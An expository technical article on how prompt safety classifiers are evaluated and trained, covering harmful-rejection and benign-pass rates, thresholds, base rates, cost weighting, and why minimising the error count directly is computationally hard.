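# The two rates of a prompt safety classifier: rejecting harmful inputs, passing benign ones, and the difficulty of optimising a yes-or-no verdict

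## What the two rates measure and why both are needed

A prompt safety classifier, or guard model, is a model that labels each input to an AI system safe or unsafe before the system acts on it. The system is usually a chatbot or an agent built on a large language model, and requests labelled unsafe never reach it. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two guard models that anyone can download. Developers add guards because language models sometimes comply with harmful requests despite their training to refuse, especially when a user disguises the request (a jailbreak). Some deployments use another classifier to check the model's answers, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes, but the focus here is on classifying prompts.

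A guard can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Developers therefore track both the share of harmful inputs that the guard rejects (H) and the share of benign inputs that it lets pass (B). Either rate is trivial to raise alone, but raising both is hard, partly because raising one tends to lower the other. It is also hard because the standard method of training neural networks needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the network changes, and a count of wrong yes-or-no verdicts changes in jumps.

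### Verdict, score and threshold

The verdict is the guard's final output, safe or unsafe. Most verdicts come from comparing a score, a continuous number that is often a probability, with a threshold. An input that scores above the threshold counts as unsafe. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial moderation services as computing a risk score S for a text and letting the text through if S is at most the threshold τ. The paper applies this rule to model outputs, but it works the same way for prompts.

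The score is less visible in guards that are themselves language models. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven guards in *DARWIN* and needed a rule to turn each one's output into a verdict. Llama Guard 3 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". For ShieldGemma, they took whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable as the next word, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two and setting a threshold of one half. That threshold is a convention, and a developer who can read the probabilities can set it to 0.1 or 0.9 instead, making the same network flag more or fewer prompts.

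### Two conditional probabilities

Qi and colleagues state the two rates as probabilities over two separate populations. Write G(x) = 1 when the guard labels input x unsafe and G(x) = 0 when it labels x safe. Then

H = Pr[G(x) = 1], with x drawn from the harmful inputs

B = Pr[G(x) = 0], with x drawn from the benign inputs

Statisticians, doctors and radar engineers all used these rates before anyone built a guard model, so each rate has several names. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists most of the names.

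| Quantity | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| H | harmful inputs rejected | recall, true positive rate, sensitivity, power, probability of detection |
| 1 − H | harmful inputs missed | miss rate, false negative rate, type II error |
| B | benign inputs passed | specificity, true negative rate |
| 1 − B | benign inputs blocked | false positive rate, false alarm rate, type I error |

A guard that blocks everything has H = 1 and B = 0, while one that passes everything has H = 0 and B = 1. A guard that ignores the input and blocks at random with probability p rejects a share p of the harmful inputs and passes a share 1 − p of the benign ones, so H + B = 1 for any p. A high value of one rate is therefore not evidence of skill unless the other rate is also known.

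*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, reports that StaticGuard catches 86% of rogue cases but also flags 78% of innocent ones. Its H + B is 0.86 + 0.22 = 1.08, barely above the 1.00 expected from flagging cases at random.

Many leaderboards combine the two rates into one number, most often the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. Artificial Analysis ranks guards by F1 but also plots recall against specificity, because two guards with the same F1 can differ in their errors, with one missing more harmful inputs and the other blocking more benign ones. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reported detection rate, false positive rate, delay and cost separately, on the ground that the right trade-off depends on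 where the guard will run. Separate reporting seems better, because a single score depends on how many false blocks are treated as equal to one miss, and that weighting is usually left unstated.

### Moving the threshold

When the threshold is lowered, the guard still blocks everything it blocked before and may block more, so H can only rise or stay the same, and B can only fall or stay the same. Each threshold gives one pair (H, B), called the guard's operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term in the same sense, for the false positive and true positive rates at a fixed threshold. As the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest, the guard goes from passing everything to blocking everything, and its operating points form a curve. Plotting H against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic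 (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar. Random guessing lies on the diagonal of this plot.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal in practice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, varied the threshold for three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, the F1 score peaked near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose further, so the customary 0.5 understated how well both could perform. The threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard. It leaned towards flagging, and a developer who wanted fewer false blocks could not get them by changing the threshold.

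On a finite test set the curve is a staircase, since the rates change only when the threshold crosses some prompt's score. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recounts the rates of a public implementation that instead drew straight lines between recorded thresholds. The implementation had reported a false positive rate of 50% at threshold 0.5 for a single-split rule with only two possible scores. Direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

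People often summarise the whole curve by the area under it (AUC or AUROC), which equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. But you can tell little from the area about any particular point on the curve. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* draws two curves with equal areas. When the false positive rate is limited to 10%, one classifier catches 80% of the positives and the other catches 50%. A guard that screens ordinary traffic will operate at the far left of the plot, well below 10%, and most of the area lies to the right of that.

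### The best attainable curve

How good can the curve get? Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson answered this in 1933. For an input x, take the likelihood ratio

L(x) = (probability of x among harmful inputs) / (probability of x among benign inputs)

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, blocking inputs in descending order of L(x) until the false positive rate reaches α gives the highest H of any rule with a false positive rate of at most α.

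The best rule blocks inputs in order of L(x), highest first. Each blocked input adds to H and uses up some of the allowance α, and L(x) is the gain in H per unit of allowance. If a rule blocks some inputs with a low ratio while passing others with a higher one, swapping them in amounts that use the same allowance raises H without changing the false positive rate, so that rule was not the best.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that all prompts fall into four kinds, and that the guard can tell the kinds apart but can't distinguish between prompts of the same kind.

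| Kind of prompt | Share of harmful prompts | Share of benign prompts | L | H if the guard blocks down to here | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for something dangerous | 50% | 1% | 50 | 50% | 1% |
| Dangerous subject inside a story | 30% | 3% | 10 | 80% | 4% |
| Medical, legal or security question | 15% | 16% | 0.94 | 95% | 20% |
| Everyday request | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

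With an allowance of 4%, blocking the top two kinds gives H = 80%. If the guard skipped the stories and used the remaining 3 points on medical, legal and security questions, it could block about a fifth of them, and H would reach only 53%. The table also shows why the best curve always bends the same way. The guard first blocks the kinds with the most harmful prompts for each benign one, so each further gain in H requires blocking more benign prompts than the last.

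The curve depends only on how the score orders prompts, so any score that rises with L(x) gives the same curve. The probability that x is harmful is one such score, so a guard that estimated it perfectly would achieve the best curve without computing a likelihood ratio. Real guards have to learn an approximate ranking from examples, because nobody can write down how probable each possible text is among harmful prompts and among benign ones, and their curves therefore lie below the ideal.

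Ranking prompts more accurately by harmfulness improves both rates, whereas moving the threshold on a fixed ranking improves one and worsens the other. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis that any attempt to reduce missed harm must reduce usefulness or usability. This is right for a single guard with a movable threshold and for a guard already on the best possible trade-off curve, but too strong for guards in general. In tests by Qi and colleagues, their own DARWIN-Guard beat the strongest rival, YuFeng-XGuard, on both average recall over nine harmful sets (95.0% against 89.0%) and the pass rate on JBB-Benign, a set of harmless prompts that guards tend to block (80.0% against 59.0%).

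### When harmful prompts are rare

H is measured only on harmful inputs and B only on benign ones, so neither depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming inputs that are harmful. Both rates can therefore be carried over to settings with different base rates, but on their own they don't show whether most of the inputs the guard blocks will be harmful or benign.

Suppose a guard rejects 95% of harmful prompts (H = 95%) and passes 99% of benign ones (B = 99%). If it screens one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 benign ones (1% of 999,000). About 9% of its 10,940 blocks are correct.

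| | H = 95%, B = 99% | H = 95%, B = 99.95% | Pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 950 | 950 | 0 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts blocked | 9,990 | about 500 | 0 |
| Share of blocks that are right | about 9% | about 66% | no blocks |
| Accuracy over all prompts | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Raising H to 100% would hardly move the 9%. Raising B from 99% to 99.95% lifts it to about 66%, although the difference between those two pass rates would be invisible on most charts. The last row shows why accuracy is useless here. A guard that passes every prompt stops no harmful ones, yet it is 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the first guard's accuracy. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the same problem for rare events in general, where a trivial classifier that always picks the majority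 class looks excellent until someone measures its precision.

The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to detectors of attacks on agents, is

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)(1 − B))

where π is the base rate. It follows that a flag is right at least half the time only if H is at least (1 − π)/π times the false positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent crime, works this out for a base rate of 1%: the tool must flag true cases at 99 times the rate of false ones. At one harmful prompt in a thousand the factor is 999, so a guard with H = 95% needs a false positive rate below 0.1%.

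One harmful prompt in a thousand is not an extreme assumption. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania. Such messages are more often cries for help than misuse, so these estimates don't directly measure the rate of harmful prompts, but they give an idea of how rare such categories are in real traffic. Test sets contain much higher proportions. In ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, about 7% are toxic. Waibl and colleagues use 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 benign ones. In the evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the samples. When they recomputed one detector's precision for a 2% attack rate, it came to 0.076, or 12 false alerts for every true one, even though the detector had a decent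 AUROC of 0.879.

Precision and F1 from a test set do not carry over to deployment. *StepShield* reports that 60% of the alerts from its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, are correct on a test set where 8.1% of cases are rogue. If the monitor caught rogue cases and passed benign ones at the same rates, but only one case in a thousand were rogue, under 2% of its alerts would be correct.

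A guard with low precision can still be useful. In the million-prompt example, 91% of the guard's blocks are wrong, but it leaves 99% of honest users alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a block does. Ten false flags for each true one may be tolerable if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check, but not if it closes the user's account.

### Two ways to make two goals one

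An optimiser needs one quantity to improve, and there are two standard ways of getting one out of H and B.

A developer can put a price on each error and minimise the total. With a cost c_miss for each missed harmful prompt and c_block for each blocked benign one, the expected cost per prompt is

π · c_miss · (1 − H) + (1 − π) · c_block · (1 − B)

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that expected loss is lowest when a guard blocks every input for which L(x) is at least (1 − π)c_block / (π · c_miss). In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, one prompt in a thousand is harmful, so the cutoff is 999 if both errors count equally. No kind of prompt reaches that cutoff, so the guard that makes the fewest errors passes everything and is 99.9% accurate. If a miss counts 200 times as much as a false block, the cutoff drops to about 5, and the guard blocks open requests and dangerous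 stories. At 2,000 times, it drops to about 0.5, and the guard also blocks the medical, legal and security questions, along with a fifth of all benign prompts.

The other way is to fix one rate and maximise the other. Maximising H with at most 4% false positives selects the same guard as the 200-to-1 weighting. Either rate can be the fixed one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) keeps recall above a minimum and minimises false positives, because false positives dominate the error when violations are rare.

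On the best curve, the two methods reach the same points. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) states that every point on that curve maximises some weighted combination of the two rates, and that every choice of positive weights leads to a point on it. A budget therefore always implies a weighting. In the four-kind example, anyone who chooses the 4% point implicitly treats a miss as equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 1,066 false blocks.

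Weighting the two errors requires an estimate of the base rate, and the best threshold changes with that rate. Capping false positives requires only a sample of benign traffic, which is easy to get. A real guard's curve can also have dents, and a cap can select a point inside a dent, but no set of weights can. Google DeepMind weighted the errors for its Gemini probes, while Anthropic set a limit on refusals for its Constitutional Classifiers. Artificial Analysis advises leaning towards whichever error does less harm to the product, so a creative-writing tool would favour B and a child-safety filter would favour H.

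### Who chose the prompts, and who labelled them

The definitions of H and B don't specify which harmful and benign inputs to use, so the measured rates depend heavily on the test set. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, ShieldGemma's recall was 92.1% on the OpenAI Moderation set and 27.2% on S-Eval. DARWIN-Guard passed nearly 100% of the prompts in six ordinary benign sets, which include school mathematics and common-sense questions, but 80.0% of those in JBB-Benign. None of these figures is a guard's true rate. XSTest, a popular set for detecting overcautious guards, includes 250 safe prompts with words that usually signal danger. A pass rate on those prompts shows how a guard handles difficult benign inputs rather than the ones it normally receives.

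Precision also depends on the mix of benign inputs. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives, which are benign sessions that resemble attacks. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

Waibl and colleagues left borderline prompts out of their input set, and two of the researchers approved every item. This makes the labels trustworthy, but the best systems' detection rates of 93–96% apply only to clear cases.

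Both rates also depend on how the inputs are labelled. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), human annotators separated derogatory uses of slurs from reclaimed ones, where members of the targeted group use the word among themselves. The guard model WildGuard flagged 100% of the reclaimed examples as harmful requests. Those verdicts are all correct under a policy that bans the words outright, but if reclaimed use counts as benign, WildGuard's pass rate on these examples is zero. The test is slightly unfair to WildGuard, which is meant to classify requests, because the examples were free-standing text. Careful labelling does not remove the difficulty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* found that even a majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review.

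Small labelling errors matter more when harm is rare, because a guard then needs a very high pass rate. A guard with B = 99.95% blocks one benign prompt in 2,000, so a single harmful prompt mislabelled as benign among those 2,000 would double its apparent false positive rate if the guard rightly blocked it. A small sample also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If a guard blocks none of 300 benign prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 1%, which is too imprecise to tell whether 9% of its blocks would be right or 66%.

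## Seven prompts and a linear classifier: why the error count is hard to minimise

The simplest way to combine H and B into one quantity is to count wrong verdicts, with each miss and each false block counting as one. This count is the sum of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, calls the share of misclassified objects the de facto standard for judging classifiers. Yet developers rarely train a classifier by minimising the error count directly, and an example with seven invented prompts shows part of the reason.

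### Eight ranges of threshold

Suppose a guard counts the alarming words in each prompt, x, and blocks the prompt when x exceeds a threshold t. Of seven prompts, three are harmful, with x = 3, 4 and 5, and four are benign, with x = 0, 1, 2 and 20. The prompt with 20 alarming words is a security lesson that names many attacks to explain them.

| Threshold t | Benign prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed | Errors | H | B |
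|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| from 0 to just under 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| from 1 to just under 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| from 2 to just under 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| from 3 to just under 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 75% |
| from 4 to just under 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 75% |
| from 5 to just under 20 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 75% |
| 20 or more | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% |

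The best thresholds lie between 2 and 3 and give one error. No threshold gives zero errors, because the benign security lesson has the highest score. Any threshold high enough to pass it also passes every harmful prompt.

### A staircase has no slope to follow

Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, changes each parameter by a small step against the slope of the loss. For a single threshold with error count E, the update is

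new t = old t − (step size) × dE/dt

The error count is a step function of t. Its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at the seven scores where the count jumps. If t starts at 10, the guard makes four errors, but the slope is zero, so the update leaves t at 10 whatever the step size. He and Little (2023) make the same point in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. For classifiers with any number of weights, the gradient of the error count is zero wherever it exists.

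Estimating the slope by trial does not help. Moving t from 2.9 to 3.1 adds one error, so the estimated slope is 1/0.2 = 5. Moving it from 2.9 to 2.92 adds none, so the estimate is zero. As the step shrinks, the estimate is almost always zero, but it is very large in the rare cases where the step crosses a jump.

A search that ignores slopes and keeps any small change that reduces the count can also stop in the wrong place. At t = 25, the guard makes three errors. Lowering the threshold past 20 raises the count to four, where it stays until t drops below 5. The search therefore stays above 20, where the guard blocks nothing, although another threshold gives only one error.

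More data makes the steps smaller relative to the total but leaves each of them flat. The expected error over a whole population of prompts is another matter. If scores vary continuously, with density f_harm(t) among harmful prompts and f_benign(t) among benign ones, and π is the base rate, then the slope of the expected error rate is

π · f_harm(t) − (1 − π) · f_benign(t)

Raising t slightly lets through both the harmful and the benign prompts that score just above it, so the slope of the error curve is the difference between the densities of the two groups at t. But a finite sample almost never contains a prompt that scores exactly t. Estimating the densities therefore means also counting prompts near t, which already smooths the staircase-shaped error count.

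A bigger network doesn't help either. To find the gradient for a weight deep inside a network, training software multiplies the slopes of all the steps between that weight and the loss. The last of these steps turns a score into a verdict, and its slope is zero, so the gradient is zero for every weight. Weighting the errors doesn't change this. If a miss counts as 200 false blocks, some jumps become 200 times taller, but the stretches between them remain flat. Cross-entropy avoids the problem by replacing the final jump with a smooth curve.

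### One threshold is easy to set exactly

A developer can find the best threshold for the seven prompts without calculus. Moving the threshold between two neighbouring scores changes no verdict, so it is enough to try one threshold in each gap. With n different scores there are n + 1 gaps, counting the ranges below the lowest score and above the highest.

The sweep is quick because each step changes one verdict. When the threshold t is below the lowest score, the guard blocks everything, so the error count equals the number of benign prompts, here four. The count falls by one when t rises past a benign prompt's score and grows by one when t rises past a harmful prompt's score. A million prompts take one sort and a million additions, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

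The same sweep can find the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, or the one that maximises H under a cap on false positives. If the developer of the seven-prompt guard insisted on no false blocks, the only choice would be a threshold of 20 or more, with H = 0. Developers can therefore train a score with one loss and then set the threshold based on the errors they care about.

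### Many weights, many splits

A better score would remove the last error. Suppose the guard uses both x and x², and blocks a prompt when

12.5x − x² − 25 > 0

This holds for x between 2.5 and 10, so the guard blocks all three harmful prompts and passes all four benign ones, including the security lesson. It is still a linear classifier, meaning it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. But training now has to set the weights as well as the threshold, and the sorting trick fails because the order of the prompts depends on the weights.

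In geometric terms, each prompt is a point with one coordinate per feature, and a linear classifier is a line, plane or hyperplane with the blocked prompts on one side. The region on that side is a half-space. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways a hyperplane can split N points in D dimensions. He and Little give his formula as

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line.

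For the seven prompts with x alone, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 splits. This matches the table, where eight gaps and a choice of which side to block make 16 rules, but "block everything" and "pass everything" each appear twice. With x and x² there are 44 splits. For 1,000 prompts and 10 features there are about 5 × 10²³ splits, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 17 million years to check them all.

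A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. A list of 1,000 numbers has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders, yet a sorting algorithm finds the right one almost instantly. When a hyperplane with no errors exists, finding one is also easy. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994) point out in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* that this is a linear programming problem, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

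When the prompts are in general position and D is at least N − 1, a hyperplane can separate them without error however they are labelled, because Cover's formula gives 2 to the power N, the number of all possible labellings. A classifier that reads 4,000 features and trains on 3,000 such prompts can therefore always reach zero training errors, though this doesn't show how well it will do on new prompts. Minimising the error count is difficult when there are many more prompts than features and even the best hyperplane makes mistakes.

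### What the hardness theorems state

For those cases there are proofs of difficulty based on NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

Given a set of positive and negative examples with integer coordinates and a number k, Höffgen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some hyperplane misclassifies at most k examples is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed answer is quick to check. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error count within a constant factor of the minimum, however large the factor. This remains true when every feature is 0 or 1, as in a guard that records only which words a prompt contains.

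Another of their theorems covers a guard that is allowed no false positives. For any fixed fraction r between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether some hyperplane can correctly classify every negative example and at least a fraction r of the positive ones. If the positive examples are harmful prompts, this means deciding whether H can reach r on the training set while B is 100%.

The proof can be restated with prompts. Let each harmful prompt be a single word, and let the benign prompts be the empty prompt and certain pairs of those words. The guard adds up the weights of the words present and blocks when the sum reaches θ. A guard with no false blocks passes the empty prompt, whose sum is zero, so θ must be positive. If the guard blocks "a" alone and "b" alone, each word has a weight of at least θ, so the pair "a b" has a sum of at least 2θ and is also blocked. A guard with no false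 blocks must therefore miss at least one of the two words in every benign pair.

To miss as few harmful prompts as possible, the guard must give up the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every benign pair. A linear classifier can do this for any such set with a weight of −1 on the words in the set, a weight of +1 on all other words, and θ = 1. Finding the smallest set is the vertex cover problem, a classic NP-complete problem. With three words and all three pairs benign, the guard has to miss two of the three words, so H is at most a third.

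Ben-David, Eiron and Long, in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements*, count right verdicts instead of wrong ones. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 415/418, or 99.3%, as many right verdicts as the best half-space. A limit on errors can be stricter or looser than a limit on lost right verdicts, depending on how accurate the best rule is. If the best rule is right on 99% of the examples, an algorithm that at most doubles the errors must be right on at least 98%, while one that comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule's number of right verdicts need only reach 90%. If the best rule is right on 80%, the minimums are 60% and about 73%.

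A limit of 99.3% would hardly matter in practice, but later proofs lowered it drastically. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) gives the strongest result here. It concerns monomials, which are rules of the form "block if the prompt has feature a and feature b but not feature c". Each monomial can be written as a half-space. Yet for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a half-space that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even when some monomial labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly.

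With ε = 0.01, finding a half-space that is right on 51% of the examples is NP-hard even when a simple rule that is right on 99% of them exists. The theorem could not extend to 50%, because either "block everything" or "pass everything" is right on at least half of any set.

### What the theorems leave open

These are all worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every data set, but they don't show that any particular collection of prompts is hard. Höffgen and colleagues suggest that their own model may be too pessimistic, because the worst cases hopefully don't occur in practice. Ben-David and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that their hard data sets are not especially strange, since in each one a ball encloses all the examples of one class and none of the other.

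The difficulty also depends on how the labelling errors arise. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can learn half-spaces when the labels are wrong at random, and that their theorem applies when an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt. Training data for a guard probably falls between these cases, because tired annotators make fairly random mistakes, while people who write jailbreaks deliberately make harmful prompts resemble benign ones.

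The theorems also apply only to algorithms that must output a half-space. In the vertex cover example, the harmful prompts are exactly those with one word, so a guard that blocks when the word count is above 0.5 and below 1.5 makes no errors. Replacing the single threshold with a lower and an upper limit also worked for the seven prompts. Höffgen and colleagues observe that a network with two hidden units can represent the data that a single unit cannot, and they take this as support for enlarging a network that fits badly.

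Allowing a richer class of rules does not always remove the difficulty, though. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) cites a hardness proof that covers algorithms free to output any rule. The proof rests on a cryptographic assumption, and it applies even when the algorithm only has to compete with half-spaces that keep a margin, which is a clear distance between the boundary and the examples they classify correctly.

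### Exact search with few features

The difficulty grows with the number of features, but if that number is fixed and small, a computer can find the true minimum. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, tested several exact and approximate methods. One was branch and bound, which discards groups of candidates once it has established that none can beat the best found so far. Their methods did at least as well as logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard linear classifiers trained on smooth losses, and clearly better on data with outliers. Outliers matter less to the error count than to those smooth losses. The security lesson, for example, counts as one error whether it contains 20 alarming words or 2,000.

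Nguyen and Sanner also observed that it is enough to check the hyperplanes that pass through D of the data points. Later, He and Little proved it. A best hyperplane can be slid until it touches a point, then pivoted about that point until it touches another, and so on until it touches D of them, without any point changing sides. A slight tilt can then put each touched point on its correct side, so only the other N − D points can count as errors.

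For the seven prompts with features x and x², this leaves 21 lines to check. The line through the harmful prompts with x = 3 and x = 5 has x = 4 on one side and all the benign prompts on the other, so tilting it slightly gives zero errors. Checking a line also gives the error count for the rule that blocks the opposite side, because if one rule makes l errors among the N − D points not on the line, the other makes N − D − l.

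He and Little turned this into an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as N to the power D + 1. For 150 points and three features, it has 551,300 planes to check, and they give its worst-case time as 1.2 seconds. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they estimate that Nguyen and Sanner's branch and bound would take nearly 317 years in its worst case.

On six small data sets, with 72 to 975 examples and at most six features, a classifier that exactly minimises the error count was 0.4 to 7 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the training data. The advantage on new data was less consistent. On one set of 89 examples, the exact classifier averaged 95.5% accuracy in training and 83.3% on held-out examples, compared with 92.1% and 85.6% for a support vector machine. He and Little conclude that exact solutions often generalise better, and their results support this on most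 of the data sets.

None of this extends to the thousands of features that a language model computes. For 1,000 prompts and 10 features, the shortcut still leaves about 2.6 × 10²³ hyperplanes, half of Cover's number. The best known exact algorithms take on the order of N to the power D steps, and Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026) argue in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* that a much faster one is unlikely. They prove that no algorithm can improve on that exponent if, as is widely believed, testing whether any D + 1 of N points share a hyperplane takes about as long.

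The proof replaces each point with a red copy and a blue copy, shifted a tiny distance in opposite directions. A hyperplane that passes well clear of a pair classifies one copy correctly and the other incorrectly. It can classify both correctly only by passing through the gap between them. If a hyperplane does this for D + 1 pairs, the D + 1 original points lie on a common hyperplane. Finding a good enough classifier would therefore solve the problem that is conjectured to be hard.

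Even if the classifier may make up to εN more errors than the best one, the same conjecture still implies a running time of about (1/ε)ᴰ. For a tolerance of 1% and 10 features, that is 10²⁰ steps.

Faster methods don't guarantee the lowest possible error count. *Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Zhai, Xia and colleagues, 2013) introduced DirectBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and reduces the error count by adjusting one weight at a time. With the other weights fixed, the count is again a staircase in a single variable, so a sweep over its steps can find the best value. This phase ends when no change to a single weight reduces the errors, even if changing two together would. DirectBoost then adds more weak classifiers to widen the margins.

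### Discrete verdicts, zero gradients and large searches

Explanations of why developers replace the error count often treat separate difficulties as one. In *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) give NP-hardness as the reason, whereas the staircase argument relies on the zero gradient. A discrete output is a third difficulty. The table shows that these difficulties can occur separately.

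| Task | Discrete output? | Useful gradient? | Hard search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one threshold on a known score | yes | no | no, n + 1 gaps |
| Find a hyperplane when a perfect one exists | yes | no | no, linear programming |
| Find the best hyperplane when all make errors | yes | no | yes, with many features |
| Train a neural network on a smooth loss | no | yes | yes, in the worst case |
| Choose among ten instructions for a guard that returns only verdicts | yes | no | no, ten candidates |

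A discrete output is a serious obstacle when the developer can see nothing else. If a guard's interface returns only "block" or "allow", the developer has no gradient to follow and no threshold to adjust, and has to search over the guard's instructions instead. A developer who owns the network can use the score behind each verdict in training.

The row on neural networks suggests that NP-hardness is not the main reason for using smooth losses. Froese and Hertrich prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that even two-layer ReLU networks, whose outputs change continuously with their weights, are NP-hard to train. Developers still train far larger networks by gradient descent and accept good solutions that nobody has proved to be the best, but the method needs a nonzero gradient to work.

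For linear classifiers, replacing the error count with a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss removes both difficulties. The loss has a slope to follow, and any minimum that gradient descent reaches is a global one. But the classifier that minimises this loss may make more errors than necessary, because the loss and the error count can have different minima.

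## Smooth losses in place of the error count: what they guarantee and where they fail

A surrogate loss charges each prompt according to how far its score lies from the threshold, and on which side. Let f(x) be the guard's logit for prompt x, so that f(x) = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Let y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. The product m = y · f(x) is called the margin. At a threshold of 0.5, a positive margin means a right verdict and a negative margin a wrong one. The three most common surrogates are

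logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m)

squared loss = (1 − m)²

The logistic loss is cross-entropy in different notation. The sigmoid converts the score f into p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the probability that a prompt is harmful. The cross-entropy is −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−f)) for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + e^f) for a benign one. Both equal the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is f for harmful prompts and −f for benign ones.

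| Margin | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Squared | Logistic | Logistic ÷ ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2.13 | 3.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The hinge and squared losses are never below the 0-1 loss, so a total loss of 10 means at most 10 errors. The logistic loss is below it for margins between −0.54 and 0, but dividing by ln 2 (using logarithms to base 2) corrects this. Oddly, the squared loss is 4 at a margin of 3, even though the verdict is right.

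Unlike the error count, the logistic loss has a nonzero slope everywhere. Its derivative with respect to the logit is p − 1 for a harmful prompt and p for a benign one. The size of the slope is 0.88 at a margin of −2 but only 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training mostly corrects the guard's wrong verdicts. The hinge loss isn't strictly smooth, because it has a corner at a margin of 1 and is flat beyond it, but its slope is −1 wherever the verdict is wrong.

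### Convex for linear models, not for networks

The logit of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of features, so all three losses are convex in the weights. This means the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is never above the average of the losses at those settings. Every local minimum is therefore a global one.

A neural network multiplies weights by one another, which makes its loss non-convex. Suppose a tiny network has the logit w₁ · w₂ · x and is trained on a single harmful prompt with x = 1. The logistic loss is 0.31 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 0.69 at the point halfway between them, (0, 0). The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so if training started exactly there, the weights would never change. Everywhere else the gradient is nonzero, and a small enough step against it lowers the loss.

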